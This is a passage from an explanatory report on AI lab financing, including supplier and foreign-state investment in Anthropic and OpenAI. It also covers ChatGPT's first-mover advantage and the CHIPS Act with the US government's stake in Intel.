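Broadcom's deal with Anthropic is more directly circular, because Anthropic doesn't have to pay Broadcom in cash. An Anthropic subsidiary leases computing equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of those fees. Anthropic adds the 9% annual interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. After five years, $1 billion of unpaid fees would become $1.56 billion of debt. The rate rises to 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and at that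 rate the debt would reach $1.9 billion.

This arrangement lets Anthropic earn money from the equipment before paying for it. But if Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose both its tenant and the rent already owed.

### Does this money inflate demand?

Critics of circular deals compare them to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, a maker of network equipment, lent young telephone companies billions of dollars to buy its products. Its sales looked strong until those companies began to fail, and Lucent lost the loans and the customers. A chip company that invests in a lab could similarly be paying for part of its own sales growth, and other firms might overestimate demand and build too many factories and data centres.

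The deals can also make suppliers' profits look better. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's private holdings gained $62.9 billion in value on its books between January and September 2026, mostly because of Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake. Neither company can spend these gains until it sells shares, and the gains would shrink if Anthropic's price fell. More broadly, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most commercial labs carry more debt relative to their income than almost any other industry would tolerate.

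Investors reply that the labs have real customers. In a November 2025 memo to financial analysts, Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent, saying that its growth did not depend on lending to customers and that the companies it invested in earned most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. OpenAI similarly defends its spending by arguing that more computing leads to better models, which bring in revenue to pay for more computing.

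The defence is fairly strong for Anthropic's recent spending. According to Mowshowitz, the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Cloud companies cannot have created most of that demand by investing in Anthropic. About 44% of revenue in the first nine months came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the buyers there are mostly other businesses that use a cloud account to pay for Anthropic's models.

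OpenAI is a harder case because it still loses money heavily. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts its operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. With losses that large, OpenAI is paying some of its suppliers with investors' money, and some of those investors are the suppliers themselves. Anthropic's figures will also become harder to interpret as it uses the Broadcom agreement, because rent paid with new debt does not reduce its cash.

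The main risk in both cases is the future commitments. Suppliers are building for sales that the labs have not yet made, and circular deals let them build more than the labs' current income could support. If too few of those sales happen, the demand will turn out to have been inflated.

### What the suppliers control

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the public offering and Google 13.4%. If Amazon exchanged all its remaining notes for shares, it would own 23.6%. None of this stock carries votes. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out who controls the company instead:

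- The founders hold a single special share, through a company they own, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters.
- Class A shares, which the public bought, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares, mostly for business partners such as Amazon and Google, carry no votes but otherwise have the same financial rights.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board.

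Suppliers get their influence from contracts. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its promised investment depend on Anthropic's revenue. Cape Fear Advisors describes a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity to Anthropic. The cloud companies also sell their own AI models, and Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that they might put their own computing needs first or learn from what they see of its business. Lina Khan, who began an inquiry into such partnerships when she led the Federal Trade Commission, said they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

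Anthropic's computing contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft total $269 billion, and each accounts for less than half of that. Anthropic could therefore survive a dispute with one supplier more easily than OpenAI could have in 2023, when Microsoft was its main investor and source of computing.

### Foreign state money

At least four state-owned investors from three countries have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, some of them in both. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, invested in Anthropic's Series F, led the Series G with Coatue, and helped lead the Series H. Temasek, Singapore's other state investment company, took part in the Series H and in OpenAI's March 2026 round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund set up in 2024 to invest in AI, helped lead the same OpenAI round, and Anthropic (2026) listed it as a large investor when announcing the Series H. The Qatar Investment Authority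 invested in Anthropic's Series F and Series G.

Neither lab has disclosed how much these funds put in. GIC led a $30 billion round, but a lead investor usually negotiates the terms and may supply only a small part of the money. The clearest figure comes from FTX's bankruptcy, in which administrators sold the Anthropic shares that Bankman-Fried had bought. In 2024, a company owned by Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, agreed to buy about $500 million of them. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

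Foreign funds have little formal power over Anthropic. Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on most matters, so a fund that owned 5% of them would have about 2.5% of the total. Foreign funds' power over OpenAI is less clear because the company has not yet published a prospectus. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's board, so MGX and Temasek cannot appoint a majority. They may still have other rights, such as access to information.

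US law gives foreign investors a reason to accept weak rights. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can recommend that the president block a foreign takeover for national security reasons. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller investments in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data.

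Some investors have to notify CFIUS in advance. For example, a fund in which a foreign government owns at least 49% must do so before buying 25% or more of the votes in such a company. A fund would need about half of Anthropic's Class A shares to reach that level today. A small stake with no special rights usually falls outside the committee's powers. The known investments therefore probably required no approval as long as they were passive, but CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the funds filed.

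Passive investors with no votes can still have informal influence over a lab that expects to need more money. In July 2025 WIRED published a message to staff in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company would seek money from the Gulf. He wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that capital, but recognised that the hope of more investment later could make it harder to refuse an investor's requests.

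Anthropic probably needs foreign state money less than it did then. Its public offering raised more than all its funding rounds up to the Series G combined, and the banks running it bought every extra share they were entitled to. OpenAI may be in a weaker position because it is still trying to complete a private round, where a few large funds matter more.

### Did the US government own any shares?

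Neither lab has announced a federal agency as an investor, though OpenAI has offered the government shares. The closest to a US government shareholder is UC Investments, which manages money for the University of California, a state institution, and took part in OpenAI's March 2026 round. UC Investments seeks returns to fund pensions and the university's endowment, and its stake gives the federal government no control over OpenAI.

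The government isn't an important customer of Anthropic either. Deccan Chronicle reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. Rijo, describing the filing, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, which makes about $33 billion for the first nine months. If the share stayed below 1%, the company earned less than $330 million from governments in that time. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure.

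The labs would probably have raised this money without federal help. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had their own reasons to invest, and investors kept paying higher prices as sales grew. Federal policy affected the labs in ways other than direct financing. In return, the government received no shares and no claim on profits beyond ordinary taxes.

The federal government does have some power over how the labs raise money. CFIUS can act against a foreign investor that wants more than a passive stake. The Securities and Exchange Commission had to declare Anthropic's registration effective before the public offering could go ahead. The commission checks only whether a company has told investors what they need to know, but a delay could still be serious for a lab that was running short of cash.

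### How long the labs could last without investors

At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic could now cover its costs for about four years without raising more money or selling anything. The share sales added about $118 billion, before fees, to the $131 billion it already had, for a total of roughly $249 billion. Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter as 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion for the quarter.

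That calculation is too generous, because Anthropic's computing bills will rise. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. If Anthropic paid its full computing commitments of roughly $800 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe $80 billion a year, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion. Anthropic doesn't need investors to pay today's bills, but it needs rapid growth or more capital to pay the later ones.

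If Google's $30 billion depends on revenue targets, Anthropic could also lose some of its funding when it most needs it. A government action that drove customers away could cost the company both sales and Google's investment.

OpenAI depends more on investors' confidence than Anthropic does, because Anthropic has been covering its operating costs from sales and OpenAI has not. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites reports of $50 billion in annualised revenue and more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres. OpenAI's commitments are about 13 times its annual revenue, compared with about 12 times for Anthropic.

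Investors have already become more cautious about OpenAI. In September 2026 it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), weak interest made it cut this to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Reports differ on how much it has received. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) gives $15 billion, a figure from CNBC in mid-November, but in early December Radar Digital still put the total at about $11 billion.

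The new valuation is almost 50% higher than the one in March, so the lower target doesn't suggest collapse. The delay to the public offering may matter more, because OpenAI can't collect the remaining $35 billion from Amazon until it either goes public or reaches the technological milestone in their agreement. That is more than it was trying to raise in the autumn.

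## What ChatGPT's early lead was worth

ChatGPT's early lead has lasted much better with the public than with businesses. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. Four years later, ChatGPT probably still has the largest audience of any chatbot. But Anthropic appears to earn more revenue than OpenAI, and rival labs' models have overtaken OpenAI's best several times.

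It is hard to say how much of ChatGPT's success came from being early, because OpenAI also had a very good model and Microsoft's money. Researchers who study first movers in other industries have faced the same problem for decades.

### Why being first can help

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the existing research and described three main advantages of entering a market first. A pioneer may keep a lead in technology because it has had more practice or won the race for a patent. It may acquire scarce assets before anyone else wants them. Its customers may stay because switching to a later brand would take time or money. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage* (2010) added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join.

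Lieberman doubts that these advantages usually last. Rivals can overtake a pioneer when technology changes quickly, and securing resources before rivals do rarely helps much in practice. Followers also save money by copying the pioneer's research and selling to customers who already understand the product. Lieberman therefore considers pioneering a better strategy for start-ups than for large companies, which can wait until the market starts to grow and then use their existing distribution.

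OpenAI's advantage was mostly that it released a chatbot first, since other labs could already build one. Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but did not release it publicly. It launched Bard, later renamed Gemini, in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted such a product. Anthropic has said it had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and also held it back.

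### How other pioneers have fared

Early studies put pioneers' average market share at about 30%. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) suspected that this was too high, because the usual databases left out failed companies and let the survivors say whether they were pioneers. In one database, 52% of businesses said they were.

Golder and Tellis instead used old articles and books, many of them written when the products were new, to find out who had sold each product first. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories and had enough information to include 36 of the categories in their main results. Of these, 17 were fairly recent consumer products, such as microwave ovens and light beer. Another 12 came from a list of markets known for long-lasting leaders, and seven had famous pioneers. The last two groups should have made pioneering look more successful than it was.

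They also looked at "early leaders", the companies with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

The missing failures explain about half the gap between the old estimate and the new one. Nineteen of the 36 pioneers survived, with an average share of 19%. Counting the other 17 as zero lowers the average to 10%.

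Early leaders entered the market an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years for products launched since the Second World War. Golder and Tellis believe these companies succeeded because they committed large resources to building the market. But the comparison is biased in favor of early leaders, because a company has to be successful already to count as one.

ChatGPT looks more like an early leader than a pioneer, because Replika had offered a chatbot companion since 2017 and Jasper was selling a writing tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2021. But if the market is language models in general, OpenAI was a pioneer, since it had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020. The classification matters because 53% of early leaders kept their lead, compared with 11% of pioneers.

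ChatGPT has led its market for four years, which is not yet unusually long, even for a pioneer. Among the products launched since the Second World War, pioneers led their markets for a median of five years.

Fast technological change makes a long lead less likely. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers failed in durable goods, such as video recorders, but only 28% in non-durable goods, such as soap, and they attributed the difference to technology. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 2016 study of European mobile phone companies, in which the pioneers of 2G lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived. AI labs release new generations of models far more often than new generations of mobile networks arrive.

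Some evidence is more favorable to pioneers. Urban and colleagues estimated in 1986 that the second company to enter a market gets 71% of the pioneer's share and the third gets 58%, but they studied only brands that had survived. Market share can also be a poor guide to profit. In 2003 Boulding and Christen found that being first reduced profits in the long run, on average. Lieberman himself now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

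### The audience for ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI reports weekly users of its products, while Google reports monthly users of the Gemini app. Both companies publish round numbers, most of which are minimums.

| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | Not disclosed |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Not disclosed |
| February to May 2025 | 400 million | 400 million |
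| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| July 2026 | Not disclosed | 950 million |
| August to October 2026 | 1.2 billion | Over 1 billion |

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the latest ChatGPT figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", though "collective" suggests that it may include other OpenAI products. Google announced on 11 August that its Gemini app had reached a billion monthly users, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026), but has not said how far past a billion it is.

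Someone who uses an app this week also counts as a user this month, so ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users mean it has at least 1.2 billion monthly users. Gemini's weekly audience could be anything up to its monthly total. An app with a billion monthly users would have a billion weekly users if all of them opened it every week, but about 230 million if each opened it on only one random day a month. ChatGPT's weekly audience could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 to about five times that of an app with a billion monthly users.

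Growth rates are easier to compare. ChatGPT's weekly user count rose by about 50% in the year to September 2026. Gemini's monthly user count rose by about 54% in the year to October, based on figures in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). On these numbers alone, Google was barely catching up.

But Gemini's users also seem to be using it more often. Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reports that daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, while monthly users only about doubled, so weekly users have probably also grown faster than monthly users.

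The app's users are also only part of Google's audience. AI Mode, which answers questions inside Google Search, had more than a billion monthly users by July. Google can offer it to people who never chose to install a chatbot, as Lieberman's account of large followers would predict.

Web traffic shows a larger change. Similarweb, which estimates visits to websites, put ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI chatbots at about 87% in January 2025 and 65% a year later. Gemini's share rose from about 6% to 22%. These estimates leave out phone apps, and total traffic was growing, so ChatGPT could lose share while gaining users.

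### Consumers and business customers

Most people use ChatGPT without paying, and trying another free chatbot takes a minute. They stay mainly out of habit. The name is familiar, the product works well enough, and it may remember things from earlier conversations. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that such inertia makes it much harder for rivals to attract users. This inertia may be the most valuable thing OpenAI gained by being early.

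ChatGPT has weaker network effects than a social network, because it becomes hardly more useful to one person when a friend joins. OpenAI is trying to strengthen its ties with customers by adding features that give them something to lose if they leave. A Chinese write-up of its September 2026 event, 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), describes a shared workspace for people and AI agents, and a "sign in with ChatGPT" button that lets subscribers use their allowance in 16 partners' products. Companies can also spend money they have already committed to OpenAI on software from 32 other firms.

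Businesses have more reason to compare models, because a small difference in quality or price can add up over thousands of tasks. They usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Many rivals accept requests in the format that OpenAI made standard, so a company can often test another model with only small changes to its software. This has made it easier for rivals to win OpenAI's customers.

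Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that ChatGPT and Microsoft's products based on OpenAI's models together accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, while Google had 7%. Menlo Ventures estimated that by December 2025 OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language model APIs had fallen from 50% to 27% in two years, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so its estimates warrant some caution.

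Revenue follows the same pattern, at about $67 billion a year for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI. The figures cover slightly different periods, and the companies may count sales through cloud partners differently. Even so, Anthropic's revenue is at least similar to OpenAI's, with a much smaller public audience. OpenAI's total revenue, including sales to businesses, is about $42 a year per weekly user.

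OpenAI still has many business customers. The Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) reports in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) that 2.5 million companies use OpenAI's products and that its work and coding tools have over 35 million weekly users.

Few businesses switch model suppliers. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo, 11% of companies had done so in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Changing supplier means testing every prompt and automated task again. Market shares still shifted because the market was growing so fast, and a company could leave its old systems with OpenAI and give its new projects to Anthropic.

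Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) found a similar pattern among 13 drug brands. Only late entrants with an innovative product could grow faster than the pioneer and slow the pioneer's growth. Anthropic's innovation was to concentrate on programming, where its models became popular before most companies had chosen a supplier.

### What competition did to prices

Between March 2023 and late 2024, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of GPT-4 output by 92% while making the model better and about three times as fast. A company with a secure lead would have had little reason to pass on so much of its savings to customers.

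Korinek and Vipra compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of serving one more customer. At that price, no firm can recover the cost of training its model.

Prices for a fixed level of quality are still falling. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which 凤凰网 describes as close to GPT-6 Astra in intelligence at a fifth of the price. But customers will pay more for extras such as speed. OpenAI sells a version of Astra that runs up to eight times as fast for six times the price. Anthropic's sales now cover its operating costs, which also suggests that competition is less severe than in 2024, at least for the company with the best business products.

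### How long a lead in model quality lasts

The LMSYS leaderboard, later renamed LMArena, lets people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. It turns their votes into scores with a formula from chess. If model A scores Δ points more than model B, A's chance of winning a comparison is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

On 4 November 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 and Google's scored 1,303. That 37-point lead gives OpenAI's model a 55% chance of beating Google's. Anthropic's best model was 54 points behind OpenAI's, which gives OpenAI's a 58% chance of beating it.

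The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 1,186 on the same list. OpenAI's latest version, released 18 months later, scored 154 points higher, a gain of about 8.6 points a month. At that pace, Google was roughly four months behind and Anthropic six. By then, 16 labs had a model that scored above the original GPT-4.

The lead has changed hands many times. These are some of the companies that held first place:

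| Date | Leading model | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | LMSYS |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | LMSYS |
| August 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | LMSYS |
| November 2024 | ChatGPT-4o (OpenAI) | LMSYS |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | LMArena |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | LMArena |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Artificial Analysis |

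GPT-4 led for about a year, and no US lab since appears to have held such a clear lead for as long. At the end of October 2026, Rijo reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped one AI index. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed first, ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. Rankings measure different skills, so the leader can vary from one to another.

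Rivals matched new methods almost as quickly as they matched better scores. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Google had an experimental reasoning model by December, and Anthropic released its own in February 2025. OpenAI kept the details secret, but knowing that the method worked helped its rivals a great deal.

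AI labs lose first place in model rankings within months and often regain it, which is unusual compared with ordinary brands. ARF's *Key elements of long term market leadership* summarises a study of 125 product categories between 1921 and 2010, in which half of leading brands lost first place over periods ranging from 12 to 52 years. Brands that lost it almost never regained it. The labs' ranking by audience size has changed much less than the model rankings, so most people do not switch to whichever model is best that month.

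### Could one lab still pull ahead?

Korinek and Vipra give several reasons why the market could end up with very few labs, the most important being the cost of training. Spending on computing for the leading models had grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year, and one estimate put the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million in 2023. If the trend had continued, computing for a model at the frontier would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026.

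Suppose each lab has to spend F on training every year, and all the labs together have G left from their revenue after paying to serve customers. The market can support at most G/F labs. If training costs triple every year while G doubles, a market that could support nine labs would have room for six after one year, four after two years, and two after three years.

So far, sales seem to have kept up with training costs. One estimate put the whole generative AI market at $3 billion in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic together now sell about $117 billion a year, 39 times as much, while training costs would have risen about 30 times if they had followed the earlier trend. The comparison is rough, because sales are not the same as G and the labs may have increased their spending faster than the trend, but it gives no sign that the market has become too small for several labs.

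The other arguments for concentration have weaknesses too:

- User data: conversations help a lab improve its models, but they are not the main source of better quality. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm can benefit more if each extra piece of data adds less than the one before.
- Other training data: OpenAI collected much of its text before publishers objected. By one count, 79% of US news sites later blocked its data-collecting software. New labs face the same barriers from the start, but Google and Meta have large collections of their own.
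- Talent: researchers want to work where there are many chips and good colleagues, so a new lab must pay more to attract them. People who leave also take knowledge with them, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.
- AI that helps to build AI: the lab with the best internal model may improve it fastest and so extend its lead. The frequent changes at the top suggest that this has not happened yet, although public rankings leave out models that the labs have not released.

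xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is good evidence that newcomers can catch up. It started in March 2023 and had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months. But Musk could raise billions of dollars and had access to data from the social network X, which few founders could match. The market is open to anyone with enough money, and the amount keeps rising.

A small number of labs therefore seems more likely than a monopoly, but that would not prove that they can charge what they like. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains, follows the economist Carl Shapiro in warning that a market may be concentrated simply because efficient firms have won customers. The labs' power over prices depends heavily on how many customers will accept a cheaper model that is good enough, which CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) considers one of the main uncertainties.

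### What the state contributed

Private money paid for ChatGPT. Every lab could use the publicly funded research that preceded ChatGPT, so that research cannot explain why OpenAI was first. CNAS contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which the US government developed through the Manhattan Project before private companies built power stations. The government mostly left ChatGPT alone, and OpenAI needed no licence to release it.

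That freedom was valuable, as OpenAI found in Italy, where the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023 and the service was offline for about a month. A similar delay in the United States at launch could have given Google or Anthropic time to release a chatbot first. But US law treated all the labs alike, so light regulation favoured whichever was most willing to release early.

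The US government later did more to protect ChatGPT's lead, through competition law. In 2020 the Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, barred Google from signing exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or the Gemini app. Without that rule, Google could have paid phone makers to offer Gemini as their only chatbot, as it had done with search. The ruling came after ChatGPT had gained about 700 million weekly users, but it removed one way for Google to win them back.

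The government got nothing from OpenAI in return, and a court order against Google gives officials no say in what OpenAI does.

Technical leads don't last long, and this may affect the labs' independence more than any of these policies. CNAS warns that a government could lose influence over an AI company that became too big to fail. At present, though, another US lab usually releases a close substitute for the best model within months. A government that falls out with one lab can therefore easily switch to a rival, as can that lab's business customers. ChatGPT's audience gives OpenAI some protection, because restricting a service that hundreds of millions of people use would be unpopular. Anthropic relies more on businesses, so it has less of this protection.

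## The CHIPS Act and the government's stake in Intel

The best AI model in any given month was almost certainly trained on chips made in Taiwan. The US government has promised tens of billions of dollars to bring chipmaking back to the United States, and in August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in Intel, the country's best-known chipmaker. The policy is large and still growing, but it has contributed little to the AI labs' success so far.

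### From a design to a finished chip

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the chips that frontier labs use, but they don't own the factories that make them. They send their designs to foundries, which are companies that manufacture chips for others.

The foundry uses light to print the patterns on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, in a process called lithography. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), compared with 193 nanometres in older machines. They make this light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin with a laser every second. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines, and each costs roughly $200 million or more.

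A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, and a mistake in any of them can ruin a chip. One wafer has room for about 63 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, which measures 8.14 square centimetres. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips with no defects is

Y = e^(−8.14 × D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44% of the chips are perfect, or about 28 per wafer, but at 0.2 only 20% are, or about 12 per wafer. Designers can make many damaged chips usable by switching off the faulty parts, but a foundry with twice as many defects still has far fewer good chips to sell. This is one reason money alone can't quickly produce a rival to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

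The processor also needs very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and joining them with tiny vertical wires. In the last step, called advanced packaging, a company mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a base with thousands of fine connections. A shortage of packaging capacity limited Nvidia's output in 2023 and 2024.

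| Step | Main companies | Main locations |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Broadcom | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, with some in Arizona |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's. TSMC makes nearly all of them. Intel has its own factories but hired TSMC to make Gaudi 3, its AI chip.

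### What the CHIPS Act pays for

Congress passed the CHIPS Act in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The law provided $39 billion for manufacturing, mostly as grants, and allowed up to $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company spends on a chip factory and its equipment. In 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35% for factories that start operating in 2026 or later. A $20 billion factory could therefore bring its owner a $7 billion tax credit.

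The Commerce Department pays the grants in stages, as a company reaches agreed milestones in construction and production. It finalised the main awards in November and December 2024:

| Company | Maximum grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | Three factories in Arizona |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | Memory factories in Idaho and New York |
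| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Factories in Texas |
| SK Hynix | $0.5 billion | Memory packaging in Indiana |
| Amkor | $0.4 billion | Chip packaging in Arizona |

Intel was also expected to receive about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a CHIPS Act programme to make chips for the military. TSMC could borrow up to $5 billion. Commerce had offered Intel loans too, but Intel declined them.

The tax credit was probably worth more to TSMC than the grant. TSMC planned to spend $65 billion in Arizona, and the grant covered about 10% of that. If all of that spending had qualified for the original 25% credit, TSMC would have received about $16 billion from the credit.

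Federal support seems to explain part of TSMC's investment in Arizona. TSMC announced the project in May 2020, two years before the law, with a budget of $12 billion. It had good reasons to build in the US anyway because its largest customers are American, but it also expected federal help, and it raised the budget to $40 billion after the law passed. In March 2025 it raised the budget again, to $165 billion, with no new grant, while President Trump was threatening to tax imported chips.

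### How Washington got its Intel shares

Intel needed the money more than TSMC did. It had missed most of the AI boom and was losing billions of dollars a year on its foundry business. Internal documents from a shareholder's lawsuit show that this gave the government an unusually strong position.

TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) summarises the documents, which WIRED reported first. Intel had received only about $2.2 billion of its grants by March 2025, when the Trump administration suspended the rest to renegotiate them. In August Trump called on Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House on 11 August to defend himself, and Trump asked him for 10% of the company.

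About a week later David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, made Intel an offer. The government would release $8.9 billion that Intel had already won, and Intel would hand over about a tenth of its stock. Shapiro acknowledged that the board could refuse. According to a summary for Intel's directors, he also warned that a refusal "will have consequences" and suggested that a friend in the administration could help Intel with customers. According to its minutes, the board found the terms unattractive but approved them within days.

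The shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing both Intel's board and the Commerce Department. Intel's lawyers argue that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. That may be true, but it doesn't show that Intel was free to refuse. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows such a deal. A judge will hear the case on 10 December (Stan 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*).

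### The terms of the deal

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its official notice to investors, gives the details. The shares came in two batches at slightly different prices:

| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the main CHIPS Act grant | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

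The average price was about 17% below Intel's closing price of $24.80 on the day of the announcement. A third party holds the Secure Enclave shares in escrow until Intel receives the matching payments. If the programme ends for any reason before Intel has received all the money, the government gets half of the remaining shares free and Intel cancels the rest. If Intel received none of this money, the government would have about 354 million shares at an average price of $16.09.

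The government got a claim on Intel's future profits whether or not Intel builds in Ohio, but it gave up some of its power to insist on factories, which were the purpose of the grant. Commerce agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the main grant as discharged, as far as the law allows. It also dropped its rights to reclaim part of the first $2.2 billion or share in profits from it, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*.

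The government has limited formal power as a shareholder. It has no seat on the board and must normally vote as the board recommends. However, it can vote freely on anything that would break the agreement or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. That exception could be important, because officials have a lot of say over what harms the relationship.

The deal also makes it expensive for Intel to give up control of its factories. The government received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. They last five years, and the government can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. At Intel's closing price of $57.40 on 27 November 2026, exercising all the warrants would have let the government buy $13.8 billion of stock for $4.8 billion. Other shareholders would bear that $9 billion difference, so they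 have a good reason to oppose selling control of the foundry.

### What the stake has earned

| Date | Share price | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (purchase) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24 billion |
| 27 November 2026 | $57.40 | $25 billion |

*The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Trump saying on 2 July that "we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months". The paper gain had peaked at about $52 billion, but the agreement barred the government from selling before late August 2026, and by then the price had fallen sharply. The November values still represent a gain of about $16 billion, although they include any shares that remain in escrow.

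It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects Intel's own progress. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had only kept pace with the semiconductor industry over the year to August 2026. Lincicome (2026), who works at Cato, cites this estimate in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*. He attributes some of the difference to Tan's recovery plan but thinks much of it comes from investors betting on political favour.

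### From one company to forty

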